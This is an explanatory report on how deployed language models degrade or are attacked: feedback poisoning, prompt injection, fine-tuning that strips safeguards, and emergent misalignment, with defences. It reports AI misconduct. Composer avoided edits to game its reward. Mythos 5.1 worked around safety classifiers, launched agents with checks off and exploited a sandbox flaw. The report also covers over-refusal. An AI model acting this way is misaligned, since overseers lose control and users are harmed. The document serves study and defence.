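The second case was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking the programmer a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but this reward function never penalized asking too often. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the function.

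Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. This is plausible for programmers, who can run the code, but less convincing where users can't check the result. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated small models that worked by day and trained each night on whichever of their attempts seemed to have gone well. In one test, the simulated customers of a service desk could see the conversation but not whether the assistant had done the task, so they often thanked it for work that had failed. A separate model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures.

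The simulated customers' politeness did damage even when they knew the result. In a shopping test, one version of the reaction-reading model mistook polite resignation for satisfaction, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training. Kongsilp then built a version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It kept four of five runs close to the ideal for two weeks, but by day 60 those four had deteriorated too, apparently because it accepted so few examples. Across 97 two-week runs, the larger the share of failures among the training examples, the worse the model ended up (a rank correlation of −0.81). These experiments show that a learning system can deteriorate over weeks without any hostile users, but they used very small models and simulated customers, so the rate of decay may not apply to a large commercial system.

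### What one hostile voter can do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether one ordinary user could deliberately change a model using only prompts and votes. The model writes the answers that go into the training data, so the user can't write them. But the user can word a prompt so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, then vote for that answer and against the true one. Once the developer trains on the votes, the model can become more likely to give the false answer to other people who ask about the subject in their own words.

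The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and the team cross-checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B, a model of similar size. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. To measure the most this kind of training could achieve, the researchers first used privileged access to write the false examples directly into the data. The table lists that result separately from the results achieved through prompts and votes.

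| Attacker's access | What the attacker wanted | Success in multiple-choice questions | Success in open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged: writes training examples | A false statement | 97% | 93% |
| Prompts and votes only | Belief in an invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompt (5% before) | No clear effect |
| Prompts and votes only | False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No clear effect |
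| Prompts and votes only | Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The open-ended results matter more, since people seldom offer a chatbot two answers to choose from. For invented facts and false news, the attack without privileged access had little effect on open-ended answers until the researchers used far more poisoned data. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false answer appeared 16% of the time. But the standard 200 poisoned examples were enough to produce insecure code, with the model leaving out a check that a program is connected to the genuine server in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

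The training method also made a large difference. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from separate up and down votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the figures were only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended questions. The paper calls the effects of the two methods comparable, but the gap is wide enough that a developer's choice of method could determine whether the attack is worth attempting.

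Ordinary votes did little to weaken the effect of the poisoned ones. When the team mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false version 73% of the time. The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, which agrees with later work on poisoned pre-training data. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of ability would not have revealed the attack.

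Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes and did the training themselves. A commercial chatbot's vulnerability would depend on how its developer filters votes, and developers seldom publish their filtering methods.

### Filtering out the trolls

Meta faced hostile users when it opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite Tay in *BlenderBot 3* as an example of what such users can do. They planned to train the model in large successive batches rather than continuously, which leaves time to inspect the data between batches, and to judge contributions partly by who had sent them.

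In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured how much harm trolls could do and how much of it a filter could prevent. They trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users, about ten per user. When every user labelled honestly, the model made errors on 4% of new messages. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate was 31%. Removing all the trolls' data, which the researchers could identify because they had created the trolls, lowered the error rate to 8%. It stayed above 4% because the model had less data to learn from.

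A real filter has to work out who the trolls are. The researchers divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one of them, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. They treated a label as suspect if it disagreed with the prediction. Removing suspect labels individually cut the error rate from 31% to 19%. The best method also measured how often each user's labels disagreed with the predictions and removed all the labels from the worst users. This cut the error rate to 12%, because people who troll once usually do it again.

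Every method failed against one type of troll, who sent only subtly toxic messages and always labelled them safe. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 21% against these trolls, and most of the filters raised it, in one case to 38%. This is probably because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the predictions matched the trolls' labels. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* could cause the same problem, because few honest users will vote on questions about an animal that doesn't exist, so a filter has little to compare the attacker's votes with.

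The filter helped less on real data. By 2023 Meta had more than 353,000 BlenderBot 3 conversations, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) classed about 30% of the participants as adversarial or abusive. A reward model trained on public votes was 80.7% accurate, and filtering by user raised that to only 82%. Training on paid workers' judgements instead raised it to 88.8%, with about a quarter as many votes. The filter may have helped little partly because the hostile users voted more honestly than they talked. Paid workers agreed with 81% of the thumbs-up votes from adversarial conversations, compared with 92% from the others.

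Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller version of the model to imitate what users had typed, which is how many people believe Tay went wrong. Its score for answer quality fell from 83.3% to 79%. When they used a reward model to separate good answers from bad ones and trained on both, the score rose to 90.4%. Human judges rated 94.4% of answers from the full-size successor, BlenderBot 3x, as good, up from 85.3% for the original. A chatbot can therefore improve by learning from a public that includes many trolls, at least when the company pays people to check some of the data.

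### Limits, tests and rollback

A developer can cap each user's votes without knowing which users are hostile. The standard attack in *LLM Hypnosis* used 200 poisoned examples. If the developer accepted at most ten votes per user in each round of training, the attacker would need 20 accounts. That would stop a casual prankster but probably not someone who can open accounts in bulk. Neither Hillel and colleagues nor the BlenderBot researchers tested such a cap.

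A developer can also give user reactions less weight overall. Meta's middle version, which gave hearts a weight of 0.1, kept about a third of the gain in hearts seen at the higher weight, with a quarter of the loss in helpfulness, and the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes. Filtering out examples that penalised proper refusals had barely helped, so they left hostile examples in the heart data and relied on the separate safety score to counteract them. This worked only partly, as safety scores still slipped in both versions trained on hearts.

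After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality to block a release. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first. These measures fit what went wrong, but tests find only the faults somebody thought to test for. A false claim about one company's shares would probably get past all of these measures. Hands-on testing is also too slow for a company that releases a new version every five hours.

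As a last resort, the developer can roll back to an earlier checkpoint. By Sunday 27 April, three days after the release began, OpenAI could see that GPT-4o was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started a rollback that took about 24 hours. The company knew which version to restore because the trouble had started with a single large update. But at its fastest pace, Cursor could release 14 new versions in three days, and a gradual change such as the decline in editing may have no clear starting point. Rollback also doesn't delete the votes, so if the developer trains on them again in the same way, the same behaviour is likely to return.

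### Learning from conversations in 2026

Votes are scarce, so researchers have begun to train models on what users say next. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do this by having a model assess its own answer twice, once as it stood and once with the user's next message added to the context. For each token yᵢ of the answer, they calculate

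Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Here π is the probability the model gives to the token, x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer up to that point. If the user complains that they asked for a plain yes or no, the model gives the extra words a lower probability after seeing the complaint, so their values of A are negative and training makes such words rarer. If the user changes the subject, the values are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

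The method works well on noisy data. Training on 14,000 unfiltered real conversations improved an 8-billion-weight model's ability to follow instructions, with a slight loss in mathematics and coding. The method also adapts quickly. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the retrained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. A hostile user could exploit this speed, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

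Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that updates an assistant's weights while people use it. A judge model reads each user reply and scores the assistant's previous answer +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a correction, the judge turns it into a hint for training. The researchers warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison a model that learns this way, and they leave the necessary filtering to future work.

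Some later studies do test false feedback. In one experiment in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), a simulated user gives deliberately misleading comments on 20%, 50% or 80% of tasks. The accompanying numerical scores stay accurate, so the test is easier than one in which the user falsifies both. *VEPA* (2026) comes closer to a real attack by concentrating the false feedback on a single safety problem, prompt injection. The VEPA guardrail system learns rules from feedback and applies each rule only after checking the evidence for it, which limited the damage from the false feedback. But a developer can check VEPA's written rules before use far more easily than a change to billions of weights.

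## What can a hostile prompt do if the model itself stays the same?

A prompt can change what a model does without changing its weights. A customer can type something that makes a company's chatbot swear, and an email can contain an instruction that makes an AI office assistant give away its owner's files. The damage depends mostly on which data the system can reach and what the surrounding software lets it do.

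### Why text alone is enough

In the notation used earlier, a model draws its answer from p_θ(y | s, m, r, x). The weights θ set the odds of every answer for every possible context, so the same weights can produce many kinds of behaviour. A model trained on much of the internet can continue a polite letter or an abusive one, and the context determines which is more likely. Safety training shifts these odds but doesn't remove the ability to write abuse.

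Developers do this training with examples of requests the model should refuse. The model also learns to refuse similar requests, but less reliably when they come in an unusual language, format or setting. Test results for the same model can therefore differ between settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, reports tests of two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful messages somewhat worse than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations.

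Text can also make a model safer. On Anthropic's chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in single messages and in longer conversations. Anthropic had found the same with another model, Opus 5, in July 2026. Only the system prompt was different.

The system prompt is only part of the context that shapes a model's output. A 500-token prompt makes up half of a 1,000-token context but only 1% of a 50,000-token one. That share is a rough guide to the prompt's influence, because developers train models to give the system prompt priority whatever its length. Even so, a long conversation can outweigh it, as probably happened with Sydney.

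### When the user is the adversary

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a British customer of the courier firm DPD, asked its chatbot about a missing parcel. The chatbot couldn't help, so Beauchamp played around with it and got it to swear and write a poem about how useless DPD was. Screenshots of the conversation drew about 800,000 views in a day. The incident caused DPD some embarrassment, and the firm switched off the AI part of the chatbot for a while.

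Other customers did not receive poems, because their conversations did not contain Beauchamp's messages. DPD blamed an error in the previous day's system update. If that is right, the update may have removed an instruction or filter that would have stopped the swearing, and DPD needed to fix the update as well as end the conversation.

The effect of a hostile prompt can outlast the conversation if the system gives away information or takes an action. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how a Stanford student got Bing Chat to reveal its system prompt, which Microsoft could not make secret again. DPD's chatbot could only write text, but if it had been able to issue refunds, the same kind of conversation could have cost the firm money.

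A user can also claim to have permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A model has only the user's text to judge by, whereas ordinary software can check which account is logged in and what it may do.

### When the user is the victim

In prompt injection, a third party writes the hostile text and the user unknowingly brings it into the system. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. The candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV for the model to approve it, so the recruiter may interview the wrong person.

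A more serious case involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's emails and documents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw called EchoLeak, which let a specially written email make Copilot expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers at the company Aim Security reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it and said in June 2025 that the flaw had affected no customers. The consequences could have been far worse if a thief had found it first.

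The danger is greatest in agents because, as Qi and colleagues point out, they may run a program, send out private data or do something irreversible. Web browsers with a built-in agent are particularly exposed, because they read strangers' pages while logged in to their users' accounts. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security firm LayerX got several of these browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to leak credentials.

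Strangers can also attack an agent by asking it for things directly, if it has its own email address or chat account. *Agents of Chaos* describes eleven cases from tests in which researchers tried to mislead such agents. In some of these cases, an agent obeyed people who were not its owners. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the tests show that this can happen but not how often.

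### Training models to rank instructions

One defence is to train the model to give text authority according to its source. Usually the developer's rules come first, then the operator's system prompt, then the user's messages. Web pages, files and tool outputs have no authority of their own. The software labels each piece of text with its source, and the developer trains the model on conversations in which instructions from different sources conflict. For example, if a travel agent program is booking a room and the hotel's page contains a command to send the guest's passport number to an unknown address, training rewards the model for ignoring the command and finishing the booking.

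*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) summarises results that OpenAI published in October 2026 for its model GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the ranking but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside material. It therefore failed against one in 10,000 direct attacks and about one in 35 indirect ones. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps for installing a program, so the model can't ignore every command it reads there.

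An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a November 2025 benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that can test this formula. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. At that rate, the formula predicts success rates of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The gap suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some situations and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. The danger from a persistent attacker is therefore greater than the single-attempt rate but less than the formula predicts.

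An attack's chance of success also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, attackers failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Rates fell during 2026. The following figures for later Claude models come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The tests differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

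| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, with attacks adapted to the model, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% (Opus 4.8: 2.09%) | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general injection test, 15 attempts | 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
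| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. Mythos 5.2 replaced it in November.

The improvement is real, since Opus 4.8 and its successors were given the same tests, but a result of 0% doesn't show that attacks can't succeed. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the inventors of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

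Something similar may be true of Google's model Gemini 4 Carbon. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark whose attacks have succeeded against the model. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but one reproducible success is enough to show that a model is not immune.

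Training a model to resist hostile users can also make it refuse too many legitimate requests. In Anthropic's June 2026 tests on coding requests related to cyber security, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Training against prompt injection can instead make an agent ignore a file's instructions when its user wanted them followed, and a count of refusals may miss this.

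### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier, such as an output filter, estimates how likely a prompt or an answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software blocks the exchange or sends it elsewhere. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more innocent users.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested classifiers on 10,000 artificial attempts to get dangerous information out of a Claude model. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The test covered attacks by users, and the classifiers screened for particular subjects, such as chemical weapons. They would not flag a planted instruction to forward somebody's invoices, because invoices are not a dangerous subject.

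Anthropic's newer systems send suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), questions on some topics, including some in cyber security, go to Opus 4.8. The company set the safeguards cautiously and admitted that they sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At 5%, somebody with 20 sessions a week would trigger them about once a week, and a programmer working on security would probably do so far more often.

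The drawback of stricter safeguards is easiest to see where Anthropic sells the same weights with and without them. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, compared the scores Anthropic published for Fable 5.1, which has the stricter safeguards, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser ones. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks had nothing to do with cyber attacks. Anthropic said in its September system card that it had chosen a wide safety margin and that the classifiers would keep blocking some benign requests.

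Rerouting can also send a correctly flagged request to a model that is easier to attack. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 happened on the weaker model that received the rerouted task. An operator therefore needs to test the two models and the switch between them together.

Other safeguards try to detect prompt injection itself. In the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the success rate against Opus 4.6 by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%. Anthropic has since combined several defences in its coding agent, Claude Code, including probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of an injection, and Auto Mode, in which a classifier decides whether the agent may take an action. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying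 that the combination brought the success rate down to about zero with Opus 5. His claim covers only Claude Code, not other products built on the same model.

Lists of forbidden phrases are much weaker because they stop only the wordings somebody has thought of, and an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### The argument that prompt injection is permanent

In December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C argues that none of these measures will remove the problem. The article starts with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, so a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately,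 so the database never treats the text as a command.

A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives commands and data as one run of text. Developers use labels, training and detectors to try to add the separation afterwards. David C concludes that developers may never be able to remove prompt injection the way they can remove SQL injection, and advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to stop it. The Decoder article on Opus 5 notes that OpenAI made a similar admission that month.

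The results for Opus 5 don't refute this argument. A parameterised query works by design even against inputs that nobody has tried, whereas a test of a model covers only the attacks it includes. But the argument doesn't show that the risk must stay high. Many useful safeguards, such as spam filters, offer no guarantee. A success rate of one in a million might be acceptable for an agent that sorts holiday photos but not for one that can move a company's money.

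David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into using powers the outsider lacks. The designer should assume this will sometimes happen and limit what the program can then do.

### Limiting what an agent can do

The simplest version of this approach came from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C quotes with approval. When a model reads text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's level. An agent that has opened a stranger's email may do only what the operator would let the stranger do. It could summarise the email for its user, but it couldn't search the company's files or send messages until it restarted without the email in its context. The safeguard works even if the injection completely fools the model, because ordinary software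 enforces the limit.

This rule is very restrictive, since people want assistants to read an email and then act on it. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich describe a more flexible system called CaMeL, which divides the work between two language models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The reader processes the untrusted text and extracts the items the program needs, such as a date or an address, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each item came from, and checks every action against fixed rules before carrying it out.

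Suppose a user asks CaMeL to send a report to the address in Monday's meeting notes. A line planted in the notes can't make CaMeL delete the user's files, because the planner wrote the steps without seeing the notes. But the line could supply a false address, so the operator also needs a rule about who may receive the report, or the software must ask the user.

In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The average loss is modest, but it varies by task. A plan made in advance works for "send the report to this address" but works badly for "read my inbox and do whatever needs doing", where the untrusted text determines the next step. Someone also has to write the rules for each tool.

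Many products ask the user to approve risky actions instead. The security company Penligent cites Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code approve 93% of such requests. Most of the requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless, but someone who has approved dozens in a day is unlikely to read the next one closely. Anthropic's Auto Mode addresses this fatigue by replacing most of the requests with a classifier's judgement, which again lowers the probability of harm but doesn't set a fixed limit.

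Fixed limits need enforcement from outside the model. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored internally, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or launching other agents with the checks switched off. Nobody had injected an instruction, and the model was trying to finish its user's task. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and read files it should not have been able to reach. An agent following injected instructions could use the same gaps, so operators have to test the barriers as well as the model.

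*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and divides an agent into seven layers, such as the model, its memory and its tools. It includes a proof that a control in one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For instance, a filter on the user's messages won't detect a command in a tool's output. The proof applies to detection, but a limit on the agent's actions can prevent harm even when the attack goes undetected. For example, an agent without permission to send files cannot send one to a stranger, even if it tries.

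Detection still helps stop an attacker who needs many attempts. David C advises operators to log what the model reads and does, and to investigate failed tool calls, which may show that somebody is refining an attack. This works less well if the attacker can practise on their own account with the same product, because the victim's employer sees none of those failures. If the risk that remains after all these measures is too high, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

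## What happens when a third party fine-tunes the model?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which a hostile prompt does not. Anyone who has the weights or an account with a fine-tuning service can do it. Most people do it for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model about their company's products, but it may undo some of the original developer's safety training.

### How a customer or a downloader retrains a model

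With a hosted service, the customer uploads a file of example conversations, each with a prompt and the answer the customer wants. The developer trains a copy of its model on them and lets the customer use the copy, but keeps the weights. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and thousands of organisations later used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. If a model has open weights, anyone can download them and train the model on their own or rented computers without the developer knowing.

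Either way, training adjusts the weights to make the example answers more likely. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

L(θ′) = −Σ log p_θ′(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the prompt in example i and yᵢ is the answer the customer wants. The loss covers only the customer's examples. If a change to the weights raises the probability of those answers but also makes the model more likely to explain how to poison someone, the loss does not penalize the second effect.

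A cheap and common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large table of weights W and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r sets how thin the tables B and A are, and α is a scaling constant. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it holds about 26 million numbers. At rank 32, B and A together hold 327,680, or 1.25% as many. They form an adapter, a small file that people can share and attach to the original model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that an attacker can publish a harmful adapter and wait for others to download it.

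### Removing safeguards, and losing them by accident

Some people fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer most harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less severely, so a company could damage a model's safety training without meaning to.

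Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, investigated which harmless training examples damage a model's safety. They fine-tuned two open models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, and then sent the models harmful requests. For each example, they calculated the gradient norm, which measures how strongly training on that example pushes the model's weights to change.

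| Training examples | Harmful requests that succeeded, Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful requests that succeeded, LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Chosen at random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Strongest push on the weights | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Medium push on the weights | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the strongest push were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as sorting text into categories. A safety-trained chatbot would normally write a paragraph, so learning to answer in one word takes a large change. Bach and colleagues suggest that such changes partly undo the safety training and let the model move back towards its behaviour after pre-training, which used far more data. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the models trained on these examples ended up closer to the pre-trained model than the others. The evidence on the direction of individual pushes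 is weaker and differs between the two models.

### Insecure code and the discovery of emergent misalignment

In both cases above, the model becomes more willing to help people who ask for something harmful. By contrast, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model trained on one narrow bad habit began to give harmful answers to people who hadn't asked for anything harmful. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026.

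The researchers paired each of 6,000 requests for programming help with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not warn of them. After training on these examples, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. The team then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm, and the team discarded incoherent ones.

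About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code in general was not the cause. Training on the same insecure code also did not have this effect when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Only the stated purpose differed between the two insecure-code datasets, so Betley and colleagues proposed that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

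The team also trained models simply to comply with harmful requests. These models did comply, but they did not show the same broad misbehaviour. The insecure-code models usually went on refusing harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent questions. The outcomes of fine-tuning therefore look different to a tester:

| Outcome | Typical training data | Response to a harmful request | Response to an innocent question |
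|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate removal of safeguards | Harmful requests with helpful answers | Usually complies | Mostly normal |
| Erosion by harmless data | Everyday tasks | Complies more often than before | Mostly normal |
| Emergent misalignment | One narrow kind of bad answer | Usually refuses | Sometimes harmful or hostile |

The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on the questions, and 20% is at the high end. The researchers had selected the eight questions because they drew interesting answers, and the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code.

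The result for training data with a benign purpose is also less reassuring than it first looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the version in which users wanted insecure code for education. The model showed significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training data, such as a statement that the task was educational, so the benign purpose had confined the misbehaviour to certain conversations without removing it.

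### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two, because any fine-tuning can erode safety a little. Each version completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how the speaker would treat someone who had betrayed them, and a model scored the completions.

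Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, larger models tended to show a larger effect (a correlation of 0.67). Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that with so few models, the two largest effects could account for the correlation.

They also saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one at which the insecure version was no more misaligned than the secure one. By then, the models had learned 93% of the task on average. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. In the other two, it kept 75% and 87%. They could not get checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, to 3% of the default.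 This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

The title *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is too sweeping, however. The researchers counted a checkpoint as safe if they found no statistically significant difference, so a small effect could have remained. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one. Early stopping also failed when models were trained on reckless medical advice, which made all 12 misaligned. That misalignment appeared when the models had learned 38.6% of the task on average, and no model kept 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Some of this may be the trained behaviour showing up in the test, because the test questions about harm and safety are close in subject to dangerous medical advice.

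Bad advice causes misalignment more reliably than bad code in other experiments too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates of 27% to 35% on 168 unrelated prompts for models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour had a rate of r before training and r′ afterwards, its score was

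Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50% to 70%, for example, scores 0.4. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero.

This shows that a small model is not necessarily safe, but it doesn't refute the link with size that Schreiber and Goldstein found, because none of the eight models had more than 70 billion weights. Ministral's score may be inflated, since training also made it worse at ordinary tasks. Qwen3.8's may be low because LoRA adapted only part of its unusual architecture. Each model was also trained only once on each dataset.

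Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions in this experiment, but it increased discrimination. A tester who used only those questions would have missed the change.

### Why would a narrow lesson spread?

Many researchers attribute emergent misalignment to a latent persona. During pre-training, a model learns to continue text written by all kinds of people, including malicious ones. If fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model more likely to write as a malicious character, it should give harmful answers on many subjects. Researchers at OpenAI found an internal "toxic persona" feature that became stronger after such training.

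*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this idea on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf had the original model read the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions that represent the kind of person speaking. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking those directions. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

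This is strong evidence that something already in the model can carry the misbehaviour. But the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, so Nadaf may have prevented it from learning to give bad advice at all, rather than specifically stopping a narrow lesson from affecting its other behaviour.

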